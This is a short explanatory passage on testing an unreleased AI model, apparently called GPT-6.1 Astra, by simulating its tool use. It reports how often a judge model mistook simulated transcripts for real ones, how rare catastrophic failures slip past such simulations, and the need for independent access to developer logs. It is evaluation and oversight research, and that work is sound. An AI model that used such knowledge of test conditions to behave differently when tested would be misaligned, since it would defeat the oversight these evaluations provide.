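The faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra are harder to simulate because they arise when a model uses tools, and an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original records and a copy of the code. A judge model that had to pick out the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the records and code, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

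A more basic limit is that simulations can miss very rare failures. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In 64% of comparisons, this version correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. But checking any forecast against the real rate requires the developer's logs, so OpenAI would be checking its own predictions unless it gave an independent evaluator access to those logs.
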